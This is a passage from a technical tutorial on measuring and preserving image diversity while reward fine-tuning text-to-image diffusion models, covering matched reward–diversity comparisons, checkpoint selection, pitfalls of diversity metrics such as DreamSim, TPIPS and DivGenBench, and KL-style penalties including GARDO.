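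The interpolated point isn't a checkpoint that you could load, but you can produce images at least that diverse. Draw each image from the later checkpoint with probability $w$ and from the earlier one otherwise. The average reward is then exactly $r$. If $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the checkpoints' DreamSim diversities for one prompt, calculated with squared distances, and $\bar e_1$ and $\bar e_2$ are their mean embeddings, the mixture's diversity is

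$$D_{\text{mix}}=(1-w)D_1+wD_2+2w(1-w)\,\|\bar e_1-\bar e_2\|^2$$

The last term is never negative, so the mixture is at least as diverse as the straight line between the two points.

This works for any two models, including the base model, and it gives a simple test of the KL penalty in Liu and colleagues' experiment. A mixture of 87% GRPO images and 13% base-model images has an average reward of $0.87\cdot0.593+0.13\cdot0.265\approx0.550$, the same as GRPO-KL's. Its DreamSim diversity is at least $0.87\cdot0.380+0.13\cdot0.748\approx0.428$, slightly above GRPO-KL's 0.415. By the same calculation, its CLIP diversity is at least 0.131, compared with 0.110 for GRPO-KL.

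On these prompts, by these two measures, the penalty did no better than replacing about one GRPO image in eight with one from the base model. You might still prefer GRPO-KL, because an eighth of the mixture has the base model's lower quality, which the averages don't show. On the list of 100 prompts, GRPO-KL has a DreamSim diversity of 0.472, while the formula guarantees only 0.444 for a mixture with the same reward. This points to a small but real benefit from the penalty.

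Most matched comparisons use actual checkpoints instead of interpolating between them. Liu and colleagues pick a checkpoint of their method, DRIFT, that slightly exceeds the baseline on the axis they want to match. This slightly understates DRIFT's advantage, as long as diversity falls when reward rises. In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) compare models that have reached the same reward. At 0.95 on GenEval, one version of their method is 9% more diverse than a run with an ordinary KL penalty and takes 7% longer to train.

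If you use the first checkpoint that passes a threshold, score it again with new seeds, since it may have passed by luck.

Two runs with the same training reward can differ in quality, because one may have earned more of its reward by hacking. Kim and colleagues therefore plot diversity against a held-out reward, which is a stricter comparison. Their method uses the base model for the earliest denoising steps in both training and sampling. Doing this only during sampling also makes an ordinary fine-tuned model more diverse, but lowers its reward. To separate the effect of training from that of sampling, they compare their model with the ordinary one over a range of sampling settings. They report up to 44% more diversity at the same reward.

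The area under a curve can also summarise it. Neupane and colleagues trained models on CLIPScore and plotted CLIPScore against the Inception Score, which is high when a classifier recognises each image confidently and finds many classes in the set. DanceGRPO's CLIPScore was slightly higher than that of their own method, iADD (0.389 versus 0.383), but its area was less than half as large (39% versus 84%). The area depends on the range of rewards it covers, so the comparison is fair only if every method covers the same range.

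The choice of diversity measure can change how methods rank. In the same experiment, BranchGRPO scores higher than DanceGRPO on the Inception Score (1.292 vs. 1.275) but lower on the average LPIPS distance between images generated from the same prompt (0.745 vs. 0.762).

The error bar on a matched comparison comes from resampling the prompts, as for a single score, but each resample requires recomputing both curves and repeating the interpolation. Extending a curve beyond its last checkpoint is unreliable because diversity can fall sharply late in a run.

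### When to stop

Early stopping means keeping a checkpoint from before the end of a run because later ones are worse for your purpose. Black and colleagues chose their checkpoint by eye. Neupane and colleagues calculate which checkpoint is closest to the ideal point, where reward and Inception Score both equal 1.

Which checkpoint is nearest to the corner depends on how you scale the axes. For the fast run in the invented example, you can rescale reward so that 0.30 becomes 0 and 0.70 becomes 1. If you rescale diversity in the same way, from the run's lowest value to its highest, the checkpoint at step 200 is nearest. If you divide diversity by the base model's value instead, the checkpoint at step 400 is nearest. Neither scaling is wrong, but each gives diversity a different weight relative to reward, and it is better to choose that weight deliberately.

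A minimum level of diversity is easier to explain, but it needs evidence that people notice or mind when a model falls below it. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Neupane and colleagues test such a level. DreamSim's human data show which of two images looks closer to a third, not when a set becomes too repetitive. A rule such as "stop at 70% of the base model's diversity" is only a convention unless someone has tested it on similar images and users.

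The result of such a rule also depends on the embedding. With a 50% threshold, the GRPO model in Liu and colleagues' table would pass under DreamSim (51%) but fail under CLIP (41%).

You can set a threshold for your own use with a small test:

1. Choose 20 prompts and about five checkpoints that cover the range from the base model to clear collapse.
2. For each prompt and checkpoint, make a grid of 16 images from the same seeds.
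3. Show the grids in random order, without labels, to people who resemble your users, and ask whether each one offers enough choice.
4. Find the diversity at which the share of "yes" answers drops below what you can accept.

The result applies only to that embedding and that kind of prompt. The acceptable level of diversity will also depend on the product. An illustrator who picks from a grid of sixteen drafts needs them to vary, while someone who asks for a single image may never notice a lack of variety.

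Once the diversity minimum is set, a sensible rule is to keep the checkpoint with the highest reward among those that stay above it and haven't lost fidelity. It's worth training for a few more evaluations after a checkpoint first fails, because one bad result may be noise and the earlier weights are already saved.

Picking the best of many checkpoints favours lucky ones. If 20 checkpoints were equally good and their scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest score would be about 0.019 above the average. Using the same seeds for every checkpoint makes the errors less independent and the effect smaller, but the score you report should still come from new prompts and seeds.

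Early stopping can only choose among the checkpoints a run produces. If every checkpoint with enough reward has too little diversity, you need a training method that keeps more diversity at the same reward. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* gives some reason to think that such methods exist. Its PPO variant, LOOP, gained both reward and diversity when its main setting, $k$, increased.

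## Where the diversity measures mislead

A reward–diversity curve is useful only if its diversity score tracks the variety that users notice. DreamSim was trained on comparisons of single images, which is a different task from judging which of two sets is more varied. Any single score also weights some differences between images more than others, and a fine-tuned model can lose the kind of variety to which the score gives little weight.

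### People need to know which variety to judge

At Google DeepMind, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, first tested whether people can compare the variety of two sets at all. They generated sets with a known answer. For flowers, they used three kinds of set:

- A: roses, each in a different colour
- B: red flowers, each of a different kind
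- C: flowers that differ in both kind and colour

A and C are equally varied in colour, and both are more varied than B. (The paper gives B and C as the tie, which contradicts its own ordering and is presumably a slip.) There were ten such combinations, including animals with backgrounds and chairs with materials.

Experts matched the known answer in only 30.0% of comparisons between sets of four images when the question didn't name an attribute, and in 82.5% when it did. With sets of eight, they matched it in 26.7% of comparisons without a named attribute and 53.3% with one, but accuracy rose to 77.9% when people first counted how many different colours or materials they saw in each set.

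Someone can reasonably find A and B equally varied, and C more varied than either, yet match the answer key on only one comparison in three, because the key is based on a question about colour that nobody asked. The 30.0% therefore doesn't mean that people are bad at judging variety. A general diversity score has the same problem because it must weigh colour against kind without any information about which matters to the user.

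If you show people grids of images to find an acceptable level of diversity, it helps to name what should vary and have them count it first. For example, you could ask "How many different poses do you see?" before asking "Is this varied enough?"

### How often Vendi scores agree with people

For the main study, Albuquerque and colleagues compared Imagen 3, Imagen 2.5, Muse 2.2, DALL-E 3 and Flux 1.1 on 86 pairs of a concept and an attribute, such as an apple and its colour. Each screen showed eight images from one model beside eight from another. Twenty annotators made 24,591 judgments, including those in the pilot tests. The paper describes ten screens for each concept-attribute pair and each pair of models, with five people judging each screen. That would require 43,000 judgments, so some comparisons must have had fewer screens or annotators. The annotators agreed closely, and no model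 was significantly more diverse than Imagen 3 or Flux 1.1.

They then computed Vendi scores for the same sets, using embeddings from several networks. When people found one set more diverse than the other, that set also had the higher Vendi score about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This rose to about 80% when people's counts for the two sets differed by more than four, as they did in about a quarter of the data. Because the annotators agreed so well with each other, noise in their judgments probably explains little of the mismatch.

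The paper and its appendix test neither LPIPS nor DreamSim. The 65% figure is for Vendi scores computed with other embeddings, so average pairwise distances could do better or worse.

Averaging over prompts makes a comparison more reliable, but it doesn't remove errors that share a cause. If a score picks the more varied set 65% of the time and its errors on 40 prompts are independent, a majority vote over the prompts is right about 97% of the time. If the errors share a cause, such as backgrounds that change on every prompt, the score can be wrong on nearly all 40.

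The gap between two sets' Vendi scores was also a poor predictor of whether people would call the sets equally diverse. In tests by Albuquerque and colleagues, the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, stayed below 0.6 for every embedding. A small gap between two checkpoints' scores is therefore weak evidence that people would find their images equally varied, even if the error bars are tiny.

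### A similarity measure that takes a question

If general similarity is ambiguous, a text prompt can specify what to compare. Wang and colleagues built TPIPS (Text-Prompted Image Perceptual Similarity) to work this way. They collected about a million human votes on 24,342 triplets of generated images. For each triplet, a language model wrote three variations of one prompt. In three images of a dog, for example, the first might stand out for its lighting, the second for its background and the third for the dog's pose. People chose the odd one out for each aspect separately, and also for the images overall.

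TPIPS starts from a vision-language model that turns an image and an instruction into an embedding. In its simpler version, the instruction names the aspect, and the similarity of two images is the cosine between their embeddings. Write $s_{12}$, $s_{13}$ and $s_{23}$ for the three similarities in a triplet. The predicted probability that people choose image 1 as the odd one out is

$$P(1)=\frac{e^{s_{23}/\tau}}{e^{s_{12}/\tau}+e^{s_{13}/\tau}+e^{s_{23}/\tau}}$$

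where $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences count. Image 1 stands out when the other two resemble each other. With $s_{23}=0.9$, the other two similarities at 0.6 and $\tau=0.1$, the probability is about 0.91. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities match the votes. A second version feeds both images into the network together, which is slightly more accurate but needs a separate pass for every pair.

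The table shows how often each measure's choice matches a randomly chosen annotator's. The second column uses outputs from 17 other image-editing, compositing and 3D methods, where people chose which of two outputs was closer to a reference. Random guessing would match 33% of the time in the first and third columns and 50% in the second.

| Measure | Odd one out, named aspect | Closer to the reference, named aspect | Odd one out, overall |
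|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 46.2% | 69.5% | 53.9% |
| DreamSim | 50.5% | 72.9% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.5% | 73.7% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.4% | 70.7% | – |
| TPIPS, one embedding per image | 64.1% | 77.9% | 66.5% |
| TPIPS, both images together | 64.7% | 79.3% | – |
| Another annotator | 67.5% | 89.3% | – |

DreamSim measures overall similarity nearly as well as TPIPS. It does worse on specific aspects, such as lighting or pose, because it gives a pair of images the same score whichever aspect is being compared. DreamSim is therefore a reasonable measure of general variety, but a poor measure of whether one particular kind of variety has survived fine-tuning.

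GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to score two images at a time from 0 to 10. When Wang and colleagues showed them all three images together, agreement on the odd-one-out test rose to 62.0% for Gemini and 57.6% for GPT-5.4. A measure can also agree with annotators more often than another annotator does. If five votes split three, one and one, two randomly drawn votes agree 44% of the time, but a measure that always picks the majority choice agrees 60% of the time.

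TPIPS doesn't fully separate one aspect of an image from another. When used to compare the number of objects, it rates a picture of two ducks as closer to other pairs of ducks than to pairs of other things. It also takes much more compute than DreamSim, and each new aspect needs a new set of embeddings. For monitoring, it makes sense to choose two or three aspects that your users care about and measure those at selected checkpoints.

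### When general and requested variety disagree

Experiments on T-DIG, a prompt-writing method from Khanuja and colleagues, show how much the choice of measure can matter. The user names an axis of variation, and T-DIG writes several versions of the prompt that differ along it. People's requests are hard to predict. Given a prompt about people at a table with laptops and books, one person wanted different laptops and camera angles, another different activities, and a third different ethnicities.

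Khanuja and colleagues compared T-DIG with ordinary sampling and with CADS, which doesn't take an axis. The table gives their results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium with T-DIG at half strength, converted into Vendi scores for sets of four images. The columns use different embeddings, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Method | TPIPS, requested axis | DINOv2 | DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|
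| Ordinary sampling | 1.63 | 2.01 | 2.09 |
| CADS | 1.89 | 2.57 | 2.68 |
| T-DIG | 2.09 | 2.41 | 2.41 |

Both general measures rank CADS first, but TPIPS ranks T-DIG first. T-DIG's training used a TPIPS score, so its lead on TPIPS needs independent support, and human ratings provide some. On this model, raters found T-DIG's images more varied along the requested axis than those from CADS, and at least as faithful to the prompt, in 64.3% of comparisons. That is probably only about 25 comparisons, so the figure alone is weak evidence. But across all four generators, T-DIG's average ratings for requested variety ranged from 7.4 to 8.3 out of 10, compared with 3.9 to 5.1 for CADS.

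DreamSim's score may still be accurate here, because CADS may well produce more variety overall but less of the kind people asked for. A fine-tuned model could likewise keep most of its DreamSim diversity while every person in its images becomes the same age.

### Artefacts that count as variety

Random damage makes images differ from one another, so it can raise a diversity score. Like Friedman and Dieng, Albuquerque and colleagues warn about pure noise, though they don't test it. A short calculation shows how damage could raise an average distance. Suppose each embedding $e_i$ gains a random error $n_i$ with mean zero, independent of the errors in the other images. The expected squared distance becomes

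$$\mathbb{E}\,\|(e_i+n_i)-(e_j+n_j)\|^2=\|e_i-e_j\|^2+2\,\mathbb{E}\,\|n\|^2$$

If the errors have an average squared length of 0.05, they add 0.10 to the squared distance between every pair. A collapsed prompt with a diversity of 0.20 would then score 0.30, or 50% higher, without any new poses or scenes. Rescaling the embeddings to unit length changes the exact amount. Damage that looks the same in every image, such as a lurid colour cast, doesn't raise the score this way and may even lower it.

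You can test how sensitive a diversity measure is to the suspected damage by making sixteen copies of one image and adding a different random sample of the damage to each. Any diversity you then measure comes from the damage. For fine grain, you can also blur the images from both models slightly and recompute LPIPS. If the fine-tuned model's advantage disappears, it came from texture. Extra limbs and melted objects survive blurring, so it also helps to look at the pairs of images with the largest distances in each grid.

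### Images that ignore the prompt

When a model stops following the prompt, its images have more ways to differ. Suppose a base model makes 40 images of a lighthouse, with every pair at a cosine distance of 0.50. A fine-tuned model makes 30 lighthouses that are only 0.30 apart, plus 10 unrelated pictures that are 0.80 from one another and from every lighthouse. Its average distance is

$$\frac{435\cdot0.30+345\cdot0.80}{780}\approx0.52$$

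The fine-tuned model scores slightly higher than the base model, even though its lighthouses are much more alike and a quarter of its images contain no lighthouse.

Khanuja and colleagues produced an extreme version of this failure by training a prompt writer for FLUX.2 [klein], a fast flow model, on text-conditioned diversity alone. Diversity rose from 0.333 to 0.617 on their 0-to-1 scale, while VQAScore fell from 0.865 to 0.228. The images varied along the requested axis but had largely stopped showing what the prompts described.

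A milder version of this problem may affect CADS. On Qwen-Image, an open generator, CADS had a DreamSim score of 0.540 on the same scale, compared with 0.194 for ordinary sampling, but its VQAScore was 0.808 instead of 0.889. Some of the extra diversity could come from images that match the prompt less well, although the averages don't show how much.

The check is to measure diversity only among images that pass a fidelity test, and to report the share that pass. In the lighthouse example, the filtered score falls from 0.52 to 0.30. The base model's images need the same test, and Vendi scores need to be computed on equal numbers of images. A strict test can reject unusual but correct images, such as a lighthouse seen from directly above, so it helps to look at some of the rejected images before trusting the filtered score.

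### The same subject in front of new backgrounds

A collapsed model may draw the same wolf against sixteen different backgrounds. The backgrounds give the images clearly different embeddings, so the average distance between embeddings can stay high. Albuquerque and colleagues suggest that this explains an odd result for Inception, the image classifier used for FID. Its embeddings measured diversity poorly on the image sets with known answers, where the background could change while the animal stayed the same, but well on real model outputs, where low diversity usually meant that the whole image repeated.

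DreamSim is probably less prone to this problem than LPIPS because it gives more weight to the foreground. But when the subject never changes, only background differences remain, and even a small weight on them produces a positive score.

You can expose the repetition by cutting out the subject with a segmentation model, placing it on plain grey, and computing diversity again. Differences in position and size can still raise the score, so if you care only about the subject's appearance, you can also crop each subject to the same frame. The grey area makes all images more alike, so the score is meaningful only when compared with that of the base model's images processed the same way. Another option is to use TPIPS with an aspect such as "the wolf's appearance".

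A third option is to have a vision-language model count the different wolves in a grid. Albuquerque and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash two sets of eight images and told it to count the different values of a named attribute and ignore everything else. It matched the known answers more often than people did. Most disagreements between people and the Gemini models were about building styles, which may be hard for non-specialists to tell apart. The prompts for those images deliberately asked for different values, so sixteen wolves that differ less would be a harder test.

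### One style for every prompt

Within-prompt scores can also miss a change that affects every prompt in the same way. Suppose the prompts ask for a pencil sketch of a castle, a watercolour of a boat and a black-and-white photograph of a street. The base model follows these instructions, so the images for each prompt already share a style. After fine-tuning, all three prompts produce glossy, golden images, but the castles, boats and streets are as varied as before. Style added little to the distances within each prompt before fine-tuning, so replacing three styles with one hardly changes the average.

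Chen and colleagues built DivGenBench to detect this kind of narrowing. It has 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four dimensions, and each prompt states what the image should look like. For example, a prompt may ask for an elderly South Asian woman with arched eyebrows, or for a fire hydrant painted in the Rococo style. The four scores work as follows:

- Identity: a face-recognition network turns each face into an embedding, and the score is the average cosine similarity between all pairs. Lower values mean more varied faces.
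- Style: each image retrieves its nearest neighbour from a collection of real paintings. The number of different paintings retrieved gives an estimate of how much of the collection an unlimited number of images would reach, and the score divides this by the same estimate for real paintings.
- Layout: an object detector draws boxes around the objects, and the score measures how little the boxes overlap between images of the same prompt.
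- Tone: the score adds the standard deviations of brightness, saturation and contrast over all the images.

The identity, style and tone scores pool images from different prompts, so they can fall when a model gives all its images a similar look. The layout score is computed separately for each prompt. The results cover FLUX.1-dev and two versions of it trained for 300 steps with HPSv2.1 as the reward.

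| Score | Base model | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (lower is more varied) | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.391 |
| Style | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.044 |
| Layout | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.389 |
| Tone | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.168 |

Flow-GRPO lost about three quarters of the base model's style score and more than half of its tone score, but less than a third of its layout score. The scales differ, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests a within-prompt measure would have understated the damage. The user study of the same models also found losses in style and tone. The benchmark's designers have a stake in the results because they published it with D²-Align, a fine-tuning method that gets the best scores.

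DivGenBench can't replace a within-prompt score. A model that draws a different face for each of the 800 identity prompts, but repeats that face every time you reuse the prompt, would score very well on identity. DivGenBench's pooled scores also don't measure whether each image matches its own prompt. If a model swapped its dark and bright images between prompts, its tone score would stay the same.

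The layout score can rise when an image is missing requested objects or when the detector fails to find them. The formula divides the total overlap of matched boxes by the larger number of boxes in the two images. If the detector finds three boats in one image and none in the other, the overlap is zero, so the pair counts as completely different. Comparing the number of detected objects with the number requested would reveal both problems.

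You can easily run a small version of the tone test on your own model. It involves choosing prompts that ask for different styles and lighting, computing the average brightness, saturation and contrast for each prompt, and measuring how much these averages vary across prompts. If they vary much less than the base model's, the fine-tuned model has probably acquired a house style. Adding a style embedding would catch changes in brushwork or rendering that don't affect brightness or colour.

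### The choice of encoder

The encoder, the network that produces the embeddings, determines which differences between images count. In 2023, Stein and colleagues recommended DINOv2 for evaluating generators in general, but it may not be the best encoder for measuring variety among images generated from the same prompt.

On that narrower question, Albuquerque and colleagues found no significant difference among their encoders over the full set of human comparisons. When the difference in counts was large, image-only networks, including DINOv2 and Inception, did best. Adding a text instruction to a vision-language encoder didn't reliably help. Asking about the attribute had no consistent advantage over asking where the Eiffel Tower is, so the embeddings probably made little use of the text. TPIPS does better on named aspects because its training data reward using the question.

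A test by Wang and colleagues gives some idea of what plain encoders respond to. It uses 48 synthetic images that combine four objects, four backgrounds and three styles, and measures how well each encoder retrieves images that share an object, a background or a style.

| Encoder | Object | Style | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 9.4 | 13.1 | 8.8 |
| DINOv2 | 13.5 | 6.8 | 10.0 |
| TPIPS, with the aspect named | 81.6 | 81.4 | 91.7 |

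DINOv2 does better than CLIP on objects and worse on style, so a score based on DINOv2 alone might be more likely to miss images converging on one style. The test is tiny and both encoders do badly on all of it, so this is only a reason to be cautious. Using two encoders from different families is safer, and if their scores disagree, it helps to look at the prompts where they differ most. A gap like the one between DreamSim and CLIP in Liu and colleagues' GRPO run might come from a loss of stylistic variety, but confirming that requires looking at the images.

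### When the measure becomes a target

All these problems get worse if you train on the diversity score, because optimisation favours any images that raise it. In the T-DIG experiments, rewarding diversity alone ruined prompt fidelity. Khanuja and colleagues restored it by penalising low VQAScore, but the language model then began writing prompts that averaged 123 words, up from 18 before training, and the extra words added changes that nobody had requested. A length penalty shortened the prompts, but the model then exploited other loopholes, which a preference score helped to close. Even with these fixes, the researchers report that training for too long leads to extra people and excessive detail. Clipping a diversity bonus, as some fine-tuning methods do, can limit the incentive to push images further apart, but the measure is still not independent of the training.

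The best check is to evaluate with a second diversity measure that training didn't use. T-DIG does reasonably well on this check. On Qwen-Image at full strength, its DINOv2 score rose from 0.209 to 0.542, even though the diversity reward used only TPIPS. If the reward includes DreamSim, DINOv2 and TPIPS are better choices for evaluation than CLIP, which is part of DreamSim.

Selecting checkpoints is a weaker form of the same optimisation. If you try 30 settings and keep the one with the highest DreamSim diversity at a given reward, you may be selecting for noise, varied backgrounds or anything else that inflates the score. Rescoring the chosen one with new seeds removes the luck in the original sample, but any bias in DreamSim remains. You can check whether the extra diversity is real with a different encoder and a blind comparison on a named attribute.

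## Penalising departure from the base model

A fine-tuning method can preserve variety without measuring it. The base model's images are already varied, so a KL penalty, which discourages the fine-tuned model from moving away from the base model, should keep some of that variety. But the penalty also slows the gain in reward, and it acts only through images that the fine-tuned model still generates. Several newer methods try to fix one of these problems.

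### How to compute the penalty

The KL divergence between two image distributions depends on the probabilities of finished images, which are hard to compute. DPOK, a reinforcement learning method from 2023, instead adds up a divergence for each denoising step. The sum is an upper bound:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_0\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(x_0\mid c)\big)\ \le\ \sum_t \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\big)\Big]$$

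The right-hand side compares whole denoising paths. It can be larger than the left because two models may reach the same images by different paths. Each step is a Gaussian with the same noise level in both models, so its term is simply

$$\frac{\|\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t)-\mu_{\text{base}}(x_t,c,t)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}$$

At each step, you run the fine-tuned and base networks on the same noisy image, square the difference between their predictions and divide by twice the noise variance. If you train only LoRA matrices, switching them off gives you the base model's prediction, so you don't need a second copy of the network.

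The formula breaks down for a sampler that adds no noise, because $\sigma_t=0$. Flow-GRPO avoids this by taking random steps. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives the GRPO objective as the usual advantage term minus $\beta$ times the divergence.

Dividing by $\sigma_t^2$ makes the penalty for a given change larger at steps with less noise. Shifting one coordinate of the prediction by 0.05 adds 0.03 to the penalty when $\sigma_t=0.2$ and 0.5 when $\sigma_t=0.05$. Samplers usually add less noise towards the end, so the penalty discourages late changes more strongly than early ones of the same size.

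GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group, so a penalty weight of $\beta$ has the same effect as a weight of $\beta\cdot\mathrm{std}$ on the raw rewards. If the standard deviation falls from 0.1 to 0.01 as the images grow alike, the penalty becomes ten times weaker relative to the reward.

### What the weight trades

He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw one to nine objects, then also prompted it for ten or eleven. They fine-tuned each model for 2,000 steps.

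| Model | Accuracy, 1–9 objects | 10 objects | 11 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| GRPO, β = 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

A strong penalty reduced the model's accuracy on the trained counts by nearly half and removed most of its ability to draw ten objects. Longer training may recover part of such a loss. In another experiment, He and colleagues used DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts a flow model's velocity without computing step probabilities. With β = 0.04, the model's GenEval score rose from 0.72 after 400 steps to 0.90 after 1,200, while diversity barely changed.

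The best evidence that the penalty preserves variety comes from comparing runs with almost the same reward. In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with several methods until each aesthetic score was close to 6.0. The average LPIPS distance was 0.646 for the base model, 0.643 after training with DPOK, which has the penalty, and 0.601 after training with DDPO, which does not.

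DPOK's aesthetic score was slightly lower (5.96 versus 6.00), but this doesn't explain the gap. Replacing 9% of DDPO's images with images from the base model would match DPOK's aesthetic score and give an LPIPS distance of at least 0.605. Yan and colleagues were testing their own method, so they had no obvious reason to favour either DPOK or DDPO. Still, LPIPS is a weak measure of variety, and DPOK had the lower ImageReward score.

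### Kinds of image the model has stopped drawing

Suppose 30% of the base model's wolves are watercolours, and fine-tuning reduces that share while keeping the proportions of the other types. The table shows the cost under the usual KL divergence and two alternatives. The usual divergence, also called reverse KL, averages over the fine-tuned model's images. Forward KL averages over the base model's, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both models with their average. (The Jensen–Shannon column adds the two comparisons instead of averaging them.)

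| Remaining share of watercolours | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| 0.1% | 0.35 | 1.46 | 0.23 |
| 0% | 0.36 | Infinite | 0.23 |

Under reverse KL, the penalty rises by only 0.05 as the share of watercolours falls from 1% to zero. The exact gradient would still push strongly against this fall, because it contains $\ln(p/p_{\text{base}})$, which has no lower limit as $p$ approaches zero. But training estimates the gradient from generated images. When the share is 0.1%, only about 2% of 24-image groups contain a watercolour, so almost no update includes one.

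The step-by-step penalty is slightly better than this suggests. Every image starts from the same distribution of noise, so the penalty keeps comparing the two models at the first steps, before the watercolours and photographs separate. At later steps it stops acting on partly finished watercolours, because the model no longer produces them.

A different divergence also changes the best possible model. For a penalty built from a convex function $f$, Sun, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, derive

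$$r(x)=\beta\,f'\!\left(\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)}\right)+\text{constant}$$

Reverse KL has $f(u)=u\ln u$, which gives the exponential weights of the reward-weighted distribution. Forward KL has $f(u)=-\ln u$, which gives $p(x)=\beta\,p_{\text{base}}(x)/(\lambda-r(x))$, where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Under forward KL, low-scoring images lose probability much more slowly. In the earlier example, the base model draws 50% photographs, 30% watercolours and 20% fantasy paintings, with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and we can choose $\beta$ for each penalty so that both reach a mean reward of 0.92.

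| Penalty | Photograph | Watercolour | Fantasy painting | Effective number of types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, β = 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 1.6 |
| Forward KL, β = 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.89 | 1.5 |

Forward KL keeps more of the lowest-scoring type, but the mix as a whole is slightly less varied.

Sun and colleagues tested these divergences in preference alignment, where the model learns from pairs of images, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward score. Putting their formula for $r$ into the usual model of human choices gives the loss

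$$L=-\ln\sigma\big(\beta f'(u_w)-\beta f'(u_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $u_w$ and $u_l$ are the ratios $p_\theta/p_{\text{base}}$ for the preferred and rejected images. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and evaluated it on 400 prompts with eight diversity metrics, including LPIPS. The α-divergences in their results lie between reverse KL (α = 0) and forward KL (α = 1).

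| Divergence | LPIPS (higher is more varied) | CLIP similarity between images (lower is more varied) | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.297 | 0.805 | 26.93 |
| Reverse KL | 0.291 | 0.845 | 27.80 |
| α = 0.2 | 0.305 | 0.844 | 27.85 |
| α = 0.4 | 0.296 | 0.838 | 27.76 |
| α = 0.6 | 0.311 | 0.837 | 27.71 |
| α = 0.8 | 0.300 | 0.842 | 27.68 |
| Forward KL | 0.296 | 0.845 | 27.82 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.299 | 0.845 | 27.85 |

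Sun and colleagues recommend the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which does best on all four of their preference scores, though by tiny margins. The LPIPS results give little reason to choose any of these divergences. LPIPS goes up and down as α increases, which looks more like variation between training runs than an effect of α. Several fine-tuned models are more varied than the base model by LPIPS, but all of them are less varied by CLIP similarity.

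Sun and colleagues suggest that the main subjects became more alike while the details became richer. This fits what LPIPS responds to, so the study is mainly of historical interest to anyone worried about diversity collapse. Two of the other metrics measure the entropy of pixels within a single image, not how much images differ from one another.

### GARDO's gated penalty

He and colleagues argue that most images don't need a penalty. It matters only when the reward model scores an image too highly, so GARDO looks for images whose reward is suspiciously high compared with other scores. For image $x$, with a training reward $\tilde R$ and $K$ auxiliary reward models $\hat R_n$, the uncertainty is

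$$U(x)=w\big(\tilde R(x)\big)-\frac1K\sum_{n=1}^{K}w\big(\hat R_n(x)\big)$$

where $w$ is the share of the other images in the batch that $x$ beats on that score. GARDO uses two auxiliary models, the LAION aesthetics predictor and ImageReward. If an image beats 95% of the others on the training reward, but only 10% on aesthetics and 20% on ImageReward, its uncertainty is 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80.

At first, GARDO penalises the 10% of images with the highest uncertainty. It increases this share by a tenth when the batch's average uncertainty rises above its range over the last 20 rounds, and reduces the share by a tenth when the average falls below that range.

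This gate targets reward hacking and can easily miss diversity collapse. A model that draws the same attractive, correct lighthouse every time would score well on all three rewards, so the gate would be unlikely to select its images. Since only a tenth of the images are penalised, a weight of 0.04 averages 0.004 per image, less than half the 0.01 that He and colleagues use for their ordinary KL penalty. They report no run that penalises every image at 0.004, or a random tenth of the images at 0.04, so their results don't show that choosing the right images matters.

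GARDO also updates the reference model from which the penalty measures departure. It replaces the reference with the current model whenever the KL loss exceeds 0.0001, and after 100 training steps at the latest. He and colleagues do this because a fixed base model becomes a worse reference as the fine-tuned model improves, and the penalty can then halt progress.

The updates also remove the limit on how far the model can drift. Suppose an ordinary penalty applies to every image and training reaches the optimum before each update. The first optimum is proportional to $p_{\text{base}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. This becomes the new reference, so the second optimum is proportional to $p_{\text{base}}\,e^{2r/\beta}$, and $n$ rounds give the same result as dividing $\beta$ by $n$. In the wolf example, ten rounds at $\beta=1$ would lead to the optimum for $\beta=0.1$, with 99% fantasy paintings. Real training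 won't reach the optimum each time, but once a kind of image has disappeared from the reference, the penalty no longer favours bringing it back.

### GARDO's diversity-aware advantage

GARDO's third component deals with variety directly. For each image in a group, it finds $d_i$, the cosine distance to the most similar other image, using embeddings from DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. It then changes the advantage:

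$$A_i^{\text{shaped}}=\begin{cases}A_i\,d_i & \text{if } A_i>0\\ A_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose two images both have an advantage of 1, but one is a near-duplicate with $d=0.05$ and the other is more unusual, with $d=0.25$. Their new advantages are 0.05 and 0.25, so the unusual image is reinforced five times as strongly. Negative advantages don't change, so being unusual doesn't help a bad image.

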